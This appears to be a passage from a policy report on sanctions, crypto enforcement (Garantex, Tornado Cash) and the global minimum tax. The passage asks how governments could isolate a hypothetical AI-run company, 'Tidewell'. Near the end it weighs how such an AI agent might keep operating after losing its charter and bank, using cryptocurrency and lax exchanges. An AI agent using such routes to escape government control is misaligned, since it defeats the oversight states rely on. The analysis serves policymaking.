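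INSTEX completed a single transaction, for medical goods, in March 2020, and its shareholders closed it in early 2023. They blamed Iran for obstructing it, but the design also had two weaknesses. INSTEX needed roughly equal trade in each direction, and Europe was buying little from Iran after it stopped importing Iranian oil. Companies that used INSTEX could also still lose their American business. EU law forbade European companies to comply with the American sanctions, but many left Iran anyway. A government could open a bank to protect AI-run companies, but that would not help much if their customers and suppliers were afraid to use it.

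Europe later reversed its position. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions on Iran, and the EU again froze the assets of Iran's central bank.

### Russia and the banks that left by choice

Russia was a larger test. After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the EU removed seven Russian banks from SWIFT in March and three more in June. Many Western banks also announced that they would leave Russia, although their governments had generally not required it. Jiao and Wei's *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade* uses records of individual Russian trade transactions to estimate how much each step reduced trade with the West.

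| Step | Russian imports from the West | Russian exports to the West |
|---|---|---|
| First SWIFT removal | −24.2% | −18.9% |
| Second SWIFT removal | −36.7% | −17.3% |
| Withdrawal of Western banks | −48.8% | −22.5% |

The banks' own decision to leave had the largest effect. Many Russian firms had dealt only with a Western bank and needed time to find a new one. Companies that used Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, also began trading less before its removal from SWIFT took effect. As with Banco Delta Asia, some of the damage came before a formal order or without one.

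Trade with countries outside the West fell less. Jiao and Wei found that firms limited the damage by using other currencies, particularly the Chinese yuan. The researchers found no significant role for barter.

### The order of December 2023

Banks in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates could still serve Russian customers, so on 22 December 2023 President Biden signed an executive order threatening them with secondary sanctions, which are penalties on foreigners for dealing with someone the United States has sanctioned. Debevoise's *Executive Order Creates New Secondary Sanctions Risks for Non-U.S. Financial Institutions* (2024) explains that the order covered support for Russia's military industry even if everything happened outside the United States. A bank could lose its access to dollars for handling a payment in yuan between a Chinese company and a Russian one. According to Akin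 Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024), the order applied to banks that provided such support "knowingly or unknowingly".

Wally Adeyemo, then the deputy Treasury secretary, explained why he expected large banks to comply. In The Kyiv Independent's *US Treasury says threat to sanction 3rd-country banks has impacted Russian funding*, he says that their Russian business is tiny compared with their business in dollars. The effects appeared within weeks:

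- **Turkey:** Exports to Russia fell by a third in the first quarter of 2024, to $2.1 billion, according to Mind.ua's *Threat of secondary US sanctions cuts off Russia's foreign trade*. Extra exports to Kazakhstan, Azerbaijan and Georgia did not make up the difference. Over the first half of the year the fall was 28.3%, as Charter 97's *Turkey Blocks Exports To Russia* reports.
- **China:** Exports to Russia in March 2024 were 15.7% lower than a year earlier, the first such fall since June 2022, according to UAWire's *Turkey and China scale back trade with Russia amid sanction fears*.
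- **The UAE:** Sources told Daily Sabah that Mashreq, an Emirati bank, was taking weeks or months to process payments for Russian oil, as were large Turkish and Chinese banks.

Banks refused lawful business as well. OSW, a Polish think tank, found that importers of cars, clothing and electronics had trouble paying even when neither the goods nor the companies were under sanctions. A bank that could lose its dollar access over an honest mistake has little reason to work out which Russian payments are allowed. If governments threatened banks over one dangerous AI-run company, the banks might close the accounts of harmless ones too.

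Russia's total imports fell by 10% between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024. Re:Russia (2024), a research project on Russian affairs, attributes the fall mainly to payment trouble and partly to a weaker rouble. Imports began to recover from the middle of 2024. The threat therefore disrupted imports, but Russian importers found ways round much of the disruption within a year.

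### The banks that took over

Some of the business went to banks with little to lose. BOFIT (2024), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reported that many Chinese banks, including the giant ICBC, had stopped accepting even yuan payments from Russian firms, while small banks with no other foreign business gained market share.

China has more than 4,500 regional banks, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia dumping the dollar for the yuan is an imperfect sanctions fix*. A payment that once passed through one Russian bank and one foreign bank might now pass through as many as five others. If each of the five charged 0.5%, the goods would cost about 2.5% more, and many Russian importers would pay that. The delays and fixed fees might be a bigger problem for a company like Tidewell, which makes many small sales.

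Governments can sanction small banks too. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned two near China's border with Russia, but China has thousands more. The threat of sanctions works best on large banks, but Washington least wants to punish those because sanctioning one would do far more damage, including to the United States. Deccan Herald's *Why haven't sanctions stopped Russia* explains that many American companies would be unable to pay their Chinese suppliers.

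China and Russia have also built alternatives to the Western systems. IESE Insight traces China's payment system, CIPS, to Iran's removal from SWIFT in 2012, and Russia's messaging system, SPFS, to a 2014 threat to remove Russia. Each use of a choke point gives others a reason to reduce their dependence on it. Cipriani and colleagues concluded in 2023 that such systems were not yet widely used across borders. There are signs of a slow move away from the dollar, however. *Dynamics of the Currency Composition of Central Bank Reserves* (2026) finds that US sanctions are associated with central banks holding a larger share of their reserves in renminbi. This correlation does not mean that the renminbi could replace the dollar in ordinary trade.

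Recent assessments find that the sanctions have hurt Russia without isolating it. *China's Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2025) calls China the "decisive enabler" of evasion by Russia and other sanctioned states. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (Simola, 2026) finds that sanctions have raised Russia's costs and that governments could still tighten the sanctions, but that sanctions alone are not enough.

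### Which countries undercut sanctions

China, which has helped Russia, is a rival of the United States, but the political scientist Bryan Early found that a sanctioning state's friends can be an even greater problem. In *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies*, he measured which outside countries increased their trade with sanctioned states, and found that the sanctioning state's close allies were more likely than others to do so, because commercial ties could outweigh political loyalty.

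An ally may expect a sanctioning state to tolerate behaviour the state would punish in a rival. Turkey, a NATO member, fits this pattern. It traded heavily with Russia after 2022, and the trade dropped once Washington threatened Turkish banks directly. States trying to isolate an AI-run entity should therefore not assume that friendly countries will follow them.

*To Comply or Not to Comply* found a similar pattern among companies in neutral countries after the sanctions on Russia. Firms that exported more to the sanctioning countries complied more, while domestic firms increased their exports of sanctioned goods to Russia. A firm's potential losses in the West predicted its behaviour better than its government's position did.

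Even so, evasion was incomplete. Makarin and Nigmatulina (2025) examined Western export bans that covered goods worth 36% of Russia's prewar imports. Russian imports of those goods from the countries that banned them fell by 55%. Russia's total imports of those goods still fell by 27% through 2023, because third countries replaced only part of the lost trade.

### When a larger coalition does worse

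Early statistical studies surprisingly found no benefit from having more countries join sanctions. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, tried to explain why. His main test covered 110 cases from a database of sanctions imposed between 1914 and 1990, excluding disputes that ended with military force. The leading state received no cooperation from other countries in 61 of these cases and a great deal in only ten.

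Drezner scored cooperation and success from 1 to 4 and controlled for other influences on the outcome, such as the economic damage on each side and whether the target received outside help. When no international organization supported the sanctions, each one-point increase in cooperation was associated with less success (a coefficient of −0.557, significant at the 1% level). When an international organization did support them, the estimated effect was slightly positive, at about +0.22. The difference between the two estimates narrowly missed significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.065), but was significant when Drezner measured the size of the target's concessions instead of success.

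Larger coalitions cost their targets an average of 3.6% of national output, compared with 1.0% when one state acted alone. Drezner's explanation is that targets of an improvised coalition expect it to fall apart, so they wait. He also considered whether states seek help mainly in the hardest disputes, which would make cooperation look harmful when it was not. Cooperation was no more common in disputes over territory or between hostile states, which counts against that idea. But he could not measure how determined each side was, and there were so few large coalitions that the result is suggestive at best.

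The American grain embargo of 1980 shows how a coalition can fall apart. President Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan. Eight days later Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised not to take advantage of the embargo. Argentina then accepted a Soviet offer of 25% above the market price. Australia and Canada increased their own sales, and the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes that year. President Reagan lifted the embargo in 1981.

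International organizations can help by compensating countries that lose money, sharing information about who is still complying, and giving leaders an excuse to resist pressure at home. In Cato Unbound's *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success* (2014), Early says that Drezner's argument has held up well and that small organizations such as the EU should be better at keeping their members in line than large ones such as the UN. Small organizations, however, leave more countries outside.

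Acting together may still be the only option for countries that would lose too much by acting alone. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) finds that 31 of the 37 economies that sanctioned Russia in 2022 were individually more exposed to Russia than Russia was to them, and none of them acted alone. A small country that depends on an AI-run company's services could likewise be willing to withdraw recognition only if its larger neighbours do so at the same time.

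## Sanctions on Garantex and Tornado Cash

The United States can cut a foreign bank off from the dollar because dollar payments pass through American banks. Cryptocurrency payments do not need a bank. A network of computers keeps a public record, called a blockchain, of what each account holds, and people pay one another by sending instructions to the network. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned two services that handled cryptocurrencies. Garantex was an exchange, a business that had managers and servers and held customers' money. Tornado Cash was mainly a set of programs that nobody could switch off.

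### Garantex without its licence

Garantex let customers trade roubles for cryptocurrency and back. Its founders registered it in Estonia in 2019, but it did most of its business in Moscow and St Petersburg. It lost its Estonian licence in February 2022, after officials there found that it had serious gaps in its money-laundering checks and was connected to accounts that criminals used. It kept operating without a licence, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russia-Based Hydra, World’s Largest Darknet Market*. On 5 April 2022 the United States sanctioned Garantex, which froze any of its property that Americans held and forbade Americans to deal with it.

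Garantex kept trading without a licence for almost three years after the United States sanctioned it in 2022. American prosecutors allege that its operators hid its accounts, so some American firms dealt with it unwittingly. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Garantex Cryptocurrency Exchange Disrupted in International Operation* puts its total business at $96 billion or more between April 2019 and March 2025. TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis firm, counted over $100 billion since the sanctions alone, as CryptoPotato's *Garantex Successor Grinex Collapses Days After Coordinated Wallet Exploit* reports. The larger figure covers the shorter period, so the two counts must differ in method. A blockchain shows every transfer but not who owns each account, so analysts have to judge which accounts belonged to Garantex.

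The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists linked at least $1.3 billion of this to crime, according to The Insider's *Sanctioned Russia-linked crypto exchange Grinex says over $10 million stolen in cyberattack*. That is about 1.4% of the total, though investigators can count only the crimes they identify. Many other customers were probably Russians who could no longer send money abroad through their banks. Cutting those banks off from the dollar had given Garantex more business.

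### The token issuer's refusal

Much of that business apparently used USDT, a stablecoin that the company Tether issues and aims to keep worth one dollar. Unlike Bitcoin, USDT has an issuer, and Tether can block the tokens at any address so that the holder cannot move them. Tether is therefore a recogniser, because holders can spend USDT only while Tether continues to accept it.

On 6 March 2025 Garantex suspended all its services, including withdrawals, and announced that Tether had blocked cryptocurrency wallets holding more than 2.5 billion roubles ($28 million). *Sanctioned Russian crypto exchange suspends services* (Fabrichnaya and Marrow, 2025) quotes its message to customers: "Tether has entered the war against the Russian crypto market." The same day, the US Secret Service seized three of Garantex's web addresses in a joint operation with German and Finnish police, who took its servers.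 The United States said it had frozen over $26 million, probably much the same money, and thanked Tether for its help. Prosecutors charged two of the men who ran Garantex. Indian police arrested one of them, Aleksej Besciokov, who died in custody that August.

| Recogniser | What it withdrew | What Garantex did next |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, February 2022 | Licence | Kept trading from Russia |
| United States, April 2022 | Dealings with Americans | Kept trading for almost three years |
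| European Union, 24 February 2025 | Dealings with Europeans | Kept trading for ten days |
| Tether, 6 March 2025 | Use of about $28 million in tokens | Suspended all services at once |

Tether's refusal seems to have hurt Garantex most. Garantex said it was suspending services because its tokens had been blocked, and Interfax-Ukraine's *USA seizes domains of Russian cryptocurrency exchange Garantex, freezes $26 mln* (2025) reports that the exchange's website went down only later. The police would have closed the exchange that day anyway, so nobody can say how long it would have lasted if only Tether had acted against it.

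If Garantex handled $96 billion in six years, it averaged about $44 million a day, so the tokens Tether blocked were worth less than an average day's business. The threat to Garantex's remaining tokens mattered more. Garantex warned that all USDT in Russian wallets was now at risk, and an exchange in that position cannot promise customers that it will be able to pay them.

Tether has since blocked much larger sums, including $344 million in two wallets linked to Iran that the Treasury asked it to freeze in April 2026, according to CoinGeek's *US sanctions Iran wallets, freezes $344M USDT*. That month the Treasury also proposed rules on how stablecoin issuers should comply with sanctions, in *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program*. A government that wants to stop an AI-run company from spending stablecoins therefore has to persuade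 one issuer, whereas it might have to persuade hundreds of banks to deny the company an account.

### Grinex and the rouble token

Grinex, the exchange that succeeded Garantex, was formed in Kyrgyzstan in December 2024, before the police seizure. After the seizure, social media channels connected to Garantex sent its customers to Grinex, which took over Garantex's debts to them by crediting them with tokens equal to their frozen balances.

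Those credits were in A7A5, a stablecoin worth one rouble. Old Vector, a Kyrgyz company, issues it for customers of A7, a payments business that the Russian bank Promsvyazbank and the fugitive Moldovan oligarch Ilan Shor created in late 2024. Promsvyazbank, which is under sanctions, holds the roubles that back each token. Tether cannot block A7A5, and the roubles are deposited in Moscow, beyond the reach of Western governments.

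A7A5's users still relied on Tether, however. According to Voice of America's Ukrainian service, the Treasury says they mainly exchanged A7A5 for more widely accepted tokens, such as USDT, and then for ordinary money. A foreign supplier who wants dollars has little use for a rouble token. The new issuer protected customers' savings from being frozen, but they still needed someone outside Russia's circle to accept payment.

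Several organisations have tried to measure this business. The Insider's *EU sanctions A7 cryptocurrency network and Russian banking executive* gives the Financial Times' count, and Boorghani's *U.S. Blacklists Crypto Network Behind Ruble-Backed Stablecoin and Shuttered Exchange Garantex* gives counts from the analysis firms Elliptic and Chainalysis. CryptoPotato reports TRM Labs' figure. Shafaq News' *US targets A7 network over Iran sanctions evasion* gives figures from A7 itself and from FinCEN.

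| Who counted | What they counted | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | A7A5 transfers in four months | $9.3 billion |
| Elliptic | A7A5 transfers per day by July 2025 | About $1 billion |
| Chainalysis | All A7A5 transfers through July 2025 | Over $51 billion |
| TRM Labs | A7A5 that wallets received in 2025 | About $72 billion |
| A7 | Its own total volume, as of January 2026 | About $91.5 billion |
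| FinCEN | Payments by companies working for A7, January 2025 to June 2026 | Over $17 billion |

Blockchain transfer totals overstate the underlying trade. If someone moves $1 million in tokens through ten wallets, the record shows $10 million of transfers, even if the same person owns all ten. A7 also has a reason to exaggerate, because it wants customers. FinCEN's figure is probably too low, because it covers only the companies FinCEN had identified.

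On 14 August 2025 the United States sanctioned Grinex, three Garantex executives and six companies in Russia and Kyrgyzstan, including A7 and Old Vector (The Hacker News, *US Sanctions Garantex and Grinex*, 2025). Subtracting Chainalysis's figure from TRM's leaves $21 billion for the last five months of that year, or about $140 million a day, far below Elliptic's daily figure for July. The sanctions may have cut use of the token sharply, but this is weak evidence because the firms count differently.

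On 16 April 2026, Grinex said that thieves had taken over a billion roubles, about $13 million, and that it was suspending operations. Kyiv Independent's *Sanctioned Russian-linked crypto exchange halts operations after $13 million cyberattack* notes that Grinex blamed foreign intelligence services but offered no evidence. An exchange in good standing can ask issuers to block stolen tokens and ask other exchanges to freeze any they receive. Grinex had complained of blocked wallets since it opened, so it had little reason to expect such help. The theft may therefore have ended Grinex, though a recognised exchange might have survived it.

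By then its customers had alternatives. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, the Ukrainian president's representative on sanctions, says in Ukrinform's *Vlasiuk* (2026) that many moved to Rapira and Aifory, both registered in Georgia. He also says that ABCeX, registered in El Salvador, appears to have taken over some of Garantex's infrastructure. Britain sanctioned all three in May 2026, along with two Kyrgyz state bodies. In July, the EU sanctioned two A7 companies and the head of the A7A5 project.

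On 1 October the United States listed the whole A7 network as a transnational criminal organisation, and FinCEN proposed forbidding American banks to handle transfers that involve companies working for it. National Law Review's *Targeting Iran Finance, Treasury Sanctions Russia-Linked Sanctions Evasion A7 Network* reports that by June those companies had accounts at about 435 financial institutions in at least 83 countries. The proposed rule would not need all of those institutions to refuse to serve the companies, because it applies to the American banks, which dollar payments pass through. The public comment period closed on 4 November. PJ Media's *U.S. Targets A7 Network Over Alleged Role in Iran Sanctions Evasion* (2026) quotes a statement in which A7 denied working with Iran and said its payments were continuing without interruption.

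American sanctions automatically cover any company at least half owned by sanctioned people. A successor entity with different owners on paper can trade until officials sanction it by name. Grinex, the successor to Garantex, had five months between the seizure of Garantex and its own listing. FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group a Financial Institution Operating Outside the United States* (2026) proposes adding the term "successor entity" to the rule in a case against Huione Group, a Cambodian financial business. A good definition would save officials from starting again with each new name. For an AI-run company, it would have to cover any business running the same agent.

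### A program without a charter

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. It has its own address, can hold cryptocurrency, and runs when a user sends it an instruction and pays the network a fee. Its developers may keep the power to change it. If they give up that power, the contract becomes immutable, which means nobody can change it, remove it or regain control of it.

Tornado Cash's developers put their contracts on the Ethereum blockchain in 2019. The contracts pool many users' deposits, which makes it hard for onlookers to tell who made a withdrawal. Judge Don Willett (2024) recounts in *Van Loon v. TREA* that more than 1,100 people took part in a 2020 ceremony that made at least twenty of the contracts, including the pools, immutable. Some users had lawful reasons for wanting privacy, including one who gave money to Ukraine's war effort and was afraid that Russian hackers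 would trace the gift to him. Criminals used it too. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that North Korean hackers sent Tornado Cash money from a theft of more than $600 million in early 2022.

No registry created the Tornado Cash pools, so none can strike them off, whereas even Bayern's company with no members needs a registry to create it. The pools have no bank account because the program holds the deposits, and they rent no servers because every computer that keeps a full copy of Ethereum also keeps a copy of them. Each user pays the fee for his own transaction, so the pools have no bills. They still need the people who run Ethereum to keep adding Tornado Cash transactions to the record.

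On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned the Tornado Cash website, 37 of its contracts and an address that took donations. The Treasury said that people had used the service to launder more than $7 billion. Nobody controlled the contracts, but Circle, which issues the second-largest dollar stablecoin, could freeze its own tokens held in them, and it promptly froze about $75,000 worth at the sanctioned addresses.

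### How users and the network responded

Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a staff study from the New York Fed, treated the announcement as a natural experiment. They found no sign that users had expected it, so they compared activity before and after. They also followed how three groups reacted:

- users, who send transactions to the network;
- builders, who collect transactions into blocks; and
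- proposers, whom the network picks at random to choose the next block and add it to the record.

Users reacted most to the sanctions on Tornado Cash. The number of transactions in its pools fell by about 72% and stayed low, and far fewer addresses used the service. The project's token, which lets holders vote on some of its affairs, lost about 60% of its market value from its peak the day before.

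However, the pools did not empty, and balances in all but the one for the largest deposits later rose above their pre-sanctions levels. This can happen even if use collapses. For example, if users once deposited and withdrew $100 million a month, and now deposit $28 million and withdraw $20 million, much less money is moving but the pool grows by $8 million a month. A larger pool hides each user better, so the program still worked for anyone willing to ignore the sanctions.

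Builders were slower to refuse Tornado Cash transactions. The large builders that Brownworth and colleagues tracked made about 79% of the blocks in the sample, and the share of blocks that included these transactions generally rose after the announcement. Many builders may have doubted that the sanctions applied to them, since the Treasury had given little guidance. In August 2023 a federal court upheld the sanctions, and several large builders then began excluding these transactions. Two builders soon made over half of the blocks that still included them.

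Brownworth and colleagues conclude that Ethereum's resistance to censorship is fragile. Few builders were involved, as they say, but a transaction needs only one willing builder. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds. If builders willing to include Tornado Cash transactions produced one block in ten, the average wait would be about two minutes, and if half of those builders gave up, it would be about four. An earlier study that Brownworth and colleagues cite found that refusals had delayed transactions by only seconds. Stopping the transactions would require nearly everyone to refuse. Similarly, keeping an AI-run company from getting a charter would require nearly every registry that could grant one to refuse.

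They also looked at whether money explained the holdouts. Blocks that included Tornado Cash transactions tended to pay proposers less than other blocks, so they infer that the motive was philosophical. Some proposers may instead have seen no legal risk, especially outside the United States. The builders who changed their behavior after the ruling were evidently considering the law.

The study compares one service before and after one event. Ethereum changed how it chooses blocks the following month, which makes the later trends among builders harder to interpret. The change does not explain the sudden fall in use, because the fall came first.

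### The ruling in Van Loon v. Treasury

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury. They lost in the trial court, but on 26 November 2024 three judges of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them. The law behind the sanctions, passed in 1977, lets the president block "any property" in which a foreigner has an interest. Willett, writing for the court, held that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner must have some control over it and be able to exclude others from it. Because nobody can change an immutable contract or keep anyone from using it, the court concluded that it is not property and that the Treasury has no power to block it.

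The Treasury pointed out that its regulations define property to include contracts and services "of any nature". Willett replied that a person can own everything on the regulations' list, and that the pools were neither contracts nor services. The Treasury also compared the pools to patents, arguing that Tornado Cash made money from them. The judges found no evidence that it did. Some people earned fees through a separate contract that the developers could still change, but nobody earned fees from the pools themselves.

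The narrow ruling leaves open whether Tornado Cash is an entity that the Treasury can sanction, and it suggests that contracts which developers can still change may count as property. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* describes a conflict with legislation on DAOs, the software-run organisations that Argentina's bill would also allow. Such legislation requires a DAO's smart contracts to be open to amendment, so a DAO that wants legal recognition may have to keep the kind of control that exposes it to sanctions.

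Willett also observed that the sanctions had not stopped the North Koreans from withdrawing their money. The sanctions did not stop the program, but the New York Fed figures show that they drove away most ordinary users. A government can isolate something it cannot switch off, as long as the people who might deal with it obey the law. The court decided only that Congress had not given the Treasury the power to sanction software that nobody owns, and said that Congress might update the law.

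The US Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025. Prosecutors had already charged three of its developers. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business but could not agree on charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. The United States also charged the third developer, Roman Semenov.

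Giving up control of the pools did not protect the developers from prosecution, although they had kept control of other parts of the service. Someone who launched an AI-run company and then resigned could face similar charges. The risk of prosecution might discourage people from creating such companies, but arresting the founder would not stop one that was already running.

### What an AI-run entity would still need

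Suppose country A has struck Tidewell, the invented forecasting company, off its register and its bank has closed the account. The AI agent still controls $40,000 in cryptocurrency, which it can spend without approval from a registry or bank. If the money is in USDT, though, Tether can block it as soon as an official identifies the address. Because the blockchain is public, one customer who has paid Tidewell can supply that address.

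The agent could hold ether, Ethereum's own currency, which has no issuer to block it, but the price of ether changes. If it fell by 30%, the $40,000 would be worth $28,000, while Tidewell's computing bill in dollars stayed the same. Tidewell would also need an exchange to pay a supplier who wants dollars. Exchanges that want to keep their banks and licences check who their customers are, and an unregistered company has trouble passing these checks. Others, like Garantex, are less careful, but their customers may suddenly be unable to withdraw anything.

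Tidewell would not need an exchange if a supplier accepted ether directly. The supplier would still have to be willing to deal with Tidewell, and could lose its own bank account for doing so if a government had sanctioned the company. Tidewell cannot avoid suppliers by running on Ethereum itself, as Tornado Cash does, because Ethereum limits how much computation fits into each block. The limit leaves room for a simple program but far too little for a large AI model. The agent therefore has to run on somebody's machines, as Garantex did until German and Finnish police seized its servers.

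Courts are the hardest of these to replace. A customer in country B owes Tidewell $5,000, and without a charter Tidewell has no standing to sue for it. It could ask new customers to pay into a smart contract that releases the money when the forecasts arrive, but the contract cannot detect whether the agent made up a forecast. Both sides would have to trust a person to report that, and the customer could not go to court if the report was false. Farmers with other suppliers would probably want a discount for that risk, or buy elsewhere.

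## The global minimum tax and the countries that stay out

Sanctions threaten a holdout or the people who deal with it. The global minimum tax instead lets other countries collect the tax if a low-tax country declines to tax a large multinational. The company pays the same amount either way, so the low-tax country cannot attract it by declining to tax it.

The tax is Pillar Two, the second part of an agreement that more than 135 jurisdictions joined in 2021 under the OECD and the G20. They wanted to end what the OECD's *Minimum Tax Implementation Handbook (Pillar Two)* (2023) calls a race to the bottom, in which countries compete for investment by cutting corporate taxes. As in the example of the ten jurisdictions, a country that stopped competing while the others continued would lose revenue.

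Members of the agreement do not have to adopt the tax. Those that do must follow common rules, and all members accept that the others may apply those rules. A low-tax member that does not adopt the tax has therefore agreed that other countries may tax the profits it leaves untaxed.

### Who collects the tax

The rules cover multinational groups with revenue of at least €750 million in two of the previous four years. A group works out its effective tax rate separately for each country. Where the rate is below 15%, a top-up tax makes up the difference, and countries may charge it in a fixed order:

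1. The low-tax country may charge a local top-up tax.
2. If it does not, the country of the group's parent company may charge a parent tax. If that country has no such tax, the right passes to the next company down the chain of ownership whose country does.
3. If no parent tax applies, other participating countries where the group operates may charge a backstop tax, for example by refusing to let its local companies deduct some of their expenses. They divide the total according to how many of the group's employees and how much of its physical property each has.

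Suppose a group earns €100 million in a haven with no corporate tax. Its parent company is in country P, and it has staff and property in countries Q and R, three-quarters of them in Q.

| Which tax applies | Haven collects (€m) | Others collect (€m) | Group pays (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The haven's local top-up tax | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| P's parent tax | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| The backstop tax in Q and R | 0 | 11.25 in Q, 3.75 in R | 15 |
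| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As long as P, Q or R takes part, the haven saves the group nothing by refusing, and it gives up €15 million. It would therefore prefer to charge the tax itself even if it did not care about tax avoidance or fear punishment. The FATF's grey list also makes a holdout's business less valuable, but the list relies on banks to treat the country's customers with more suspicion.

The example leaves out an exclusion for payroll and physical assets. A group may subtract a percentage of both from its profit before calculating the top-up. If that comes to €20 million, the tax falls to 15% of €80 million, or €12 million, and the haven can still offer a zero rate on the excluded €20 million. The exclusion protects countries that attract factories and jobs. An AI-run company that has no employees and rents its servers would get little or nothing from it.

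### Low-tax countries that adopted it

More than 60 countries and territories had put the global minimum tax rules into effect by July 2026, according to Reuters' *OECD says global minimum tax boosted revenue, not job losses*. They include places in the Channel Islands and the Middle East that had not previously tried to tax multinationals at 15%, as Bloomberg Tax's *UK, EU Must Grapple With Implications of OECD Side-by-Side Deal* notes. Jersey, for example, announced a parent tax and a separate income tax for multinationals, but no backstop tax, according to Carey Olsen's *Jersey's implementation of the OECD Pillar Two rules* (2024).

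Bermuda has charged a 15% corporate income tax since January 2025. The tax applies only to groups above the €750 million threshold (The Legal 500, *A Corporate & Finance Overview*, 2026). The Government of Bermuda's *Budget Press Conference Remarks* (2026) put the first receipts at $279 million, against a forecast of $187.5 million. Hartnell's *Healthcare the focus of 2026 govt budget* (2026) gives the figures for the Bahamas, and The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026) gives those for Ireland.

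| Place | First figure | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Bermuda | $279 million received in 2025–26 | $753 million in 2026–27 |
| Bahamas | $130 million projected for 2025–26 | $350 million in 2026–27 |
| Ireland | About €2 billion in 2026 | €5 billion in 2027, then about €3 billion a year |

Ireland's forecast peaks in 2027 because some companies will pay for two periods that year. Bermuda expects the tax to supply more than a third of its government revenue in 2026–27. It plans to repay $605 million of debt and to avoid relying on the tax for everyday spending, because it expects receipts to fall. Bermuda used to attract companies by not taxing their profits, but the revenue now gives it a strong reason to keep the tax.

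In Elsayyad and Konrad's model, a high-tax country has to pay havens to close. Under Pillar Two, multinationals pay the havens instead. This costs high-tax countries less, but much of the new revenue goes to the havens. High-tax countries benefit mainly if companies have less reason to move profits out of them.

Swissinfo's *Swiss tax revenues get bump from OECD minimum tax rate* (2026) cites an estimate by the consulting firm Deloitte that the largest listed Swiss companies would pay 564 million francs in top-up taxes for 2025, at home and abroad. That was more than double the 2024 figure, but Deloitte's experts doubted that Switzerland would collect the 1.5 to 3.5 billion francs its government had expected. Deloitte's estimate leaves out Swiss subsidiaries of foreign companies, so it is not directly comparable with the government's.

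The OECD estimates that the tax raised between €79 billion and €109 billion worldwide in 2024. *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax* (Contreras, Hugger and Zawisza, 2026), the working paper behind this estimate, compares groups just above the €750 million threshold with groups just below it, before and after the tax began. Effective tax rates rose among the groups that had to pay, and the OECD (2026) reports no statistically significant fall in their investment or employment. The comparison is sensible because the two sets of groups should otherwise be similar. But it covers only one year, and the largest multinationals, which have the most elaborate tax arrangements, are far above the threshold.

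Michel (2026), in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points*, objects that the revenue is far below what the OECD promised and modest compared with the costs of the tax. The forecasts had assumed that nearly every country would take part, but Michel counts only about 55 of 140 that had started to. The shortfall weakens the case for the tax as a source of money, but it is less useful for judging whether the rules changed the havens' incentives, because a tax can discourage profit shifting without collecting much.

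### How low-tax countries still compete

A government can charge the 15% and return some of it as a subsidy. Suppose a company earns €100 million, owes €15 million in tax and receives a tax credit of €10 million. If the credit reduces its tax to €5 million, the top-up takes back the €10 million. But some credits are refundable, meaning the government must pay them in cash within four years if the company owes too little tax to use them. The rules treat a refundable credit as extra income, so the company has income of €110 million and has paid €15 million, a rate of 13.6%. The top-up is then €1.5 million, and the company keeps €8.5 million of the subsidy.

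In January 2026 the members agreed to allow more of these incentives. The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026) lets companies count certain credits for spending or production as tax paid. The standard limit is 5.5% of local payroll or of the yearly depreciation of physical assets, whichever is larger. A company with a payroll of €40 million could receive €2.2 million in credits without triggering a top-up. The limit ties the subsidy to real activity, so a country with few workers and factories has less to offer.

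Bermuda passed a tax credit law in 2025, and its government expects receipts to moderate as the credits take effect. Members of the agreement are still working on rules against "related benefits", which are payments that return the tax to the companies that paid it. Skadden's *Navigating Pillar Two* (2026) warns that such payments would undermine the local top-up taxes the January agreement depends on. If a haven collected €15 million and gave back €14 million, the group would again save money by moving its profits there.

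The tax also exempts smaller companies. Cayman Finance, an industry body, points out that even low-tax countries adopting the rules had no plans to tax companies below the threshold. The Cayman Islands have not adopted a local top-up tax, and a report on their reinsurance business, quoted in The Royal Gazette, says they will remain "completely tax neutral". Other countries therefore have the right to tax some large groups' Cayman profits. Staying out probably costs the islands less than it would cost Bermuda, because many of their customers are small companies, American companies or investment funds, which the rules exclude.

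### The exemption for American groups

The United States had been one of the strongest backers of Pillar Two, but President Trump announced on his first day back in office that the deal had no force there. Without an American parent tax, other countries could apply their own parent taxes only to subsidiaries that an American group owned through a company on their territory. They needed the backstop tax to reach the group's other low-taxed profits, including any in the United States. Congress then drafted measures against countries that adopted the backstop tax. Accounting Today's *OECD finalizes agreement on global minimum tax* calls one of these measures a "revenge tax".

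Sarson (2026) reports in *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump's exemption* that in June 2025 the G7, seven large rich democracies, agreed to exclude American groups, and Congress left the revenge tax out of its final law. On 5 January 2026 the wider membership, by then 147 countries and jurisdictions, adopted the exclusion as part of its "side-by-side package". A group can now escape both the parent tax and the backstop tax if its ultimate parent is in a country whose own laws impose a minimum tax on domestic and foreign profits. By mid-2026 only the United States had qualified. The US Treasury called the result a "historic victory" in *Treasury Secures Agreement to Exempt U.S.-Headquartered Companies from Biden Global Tax Plan*.

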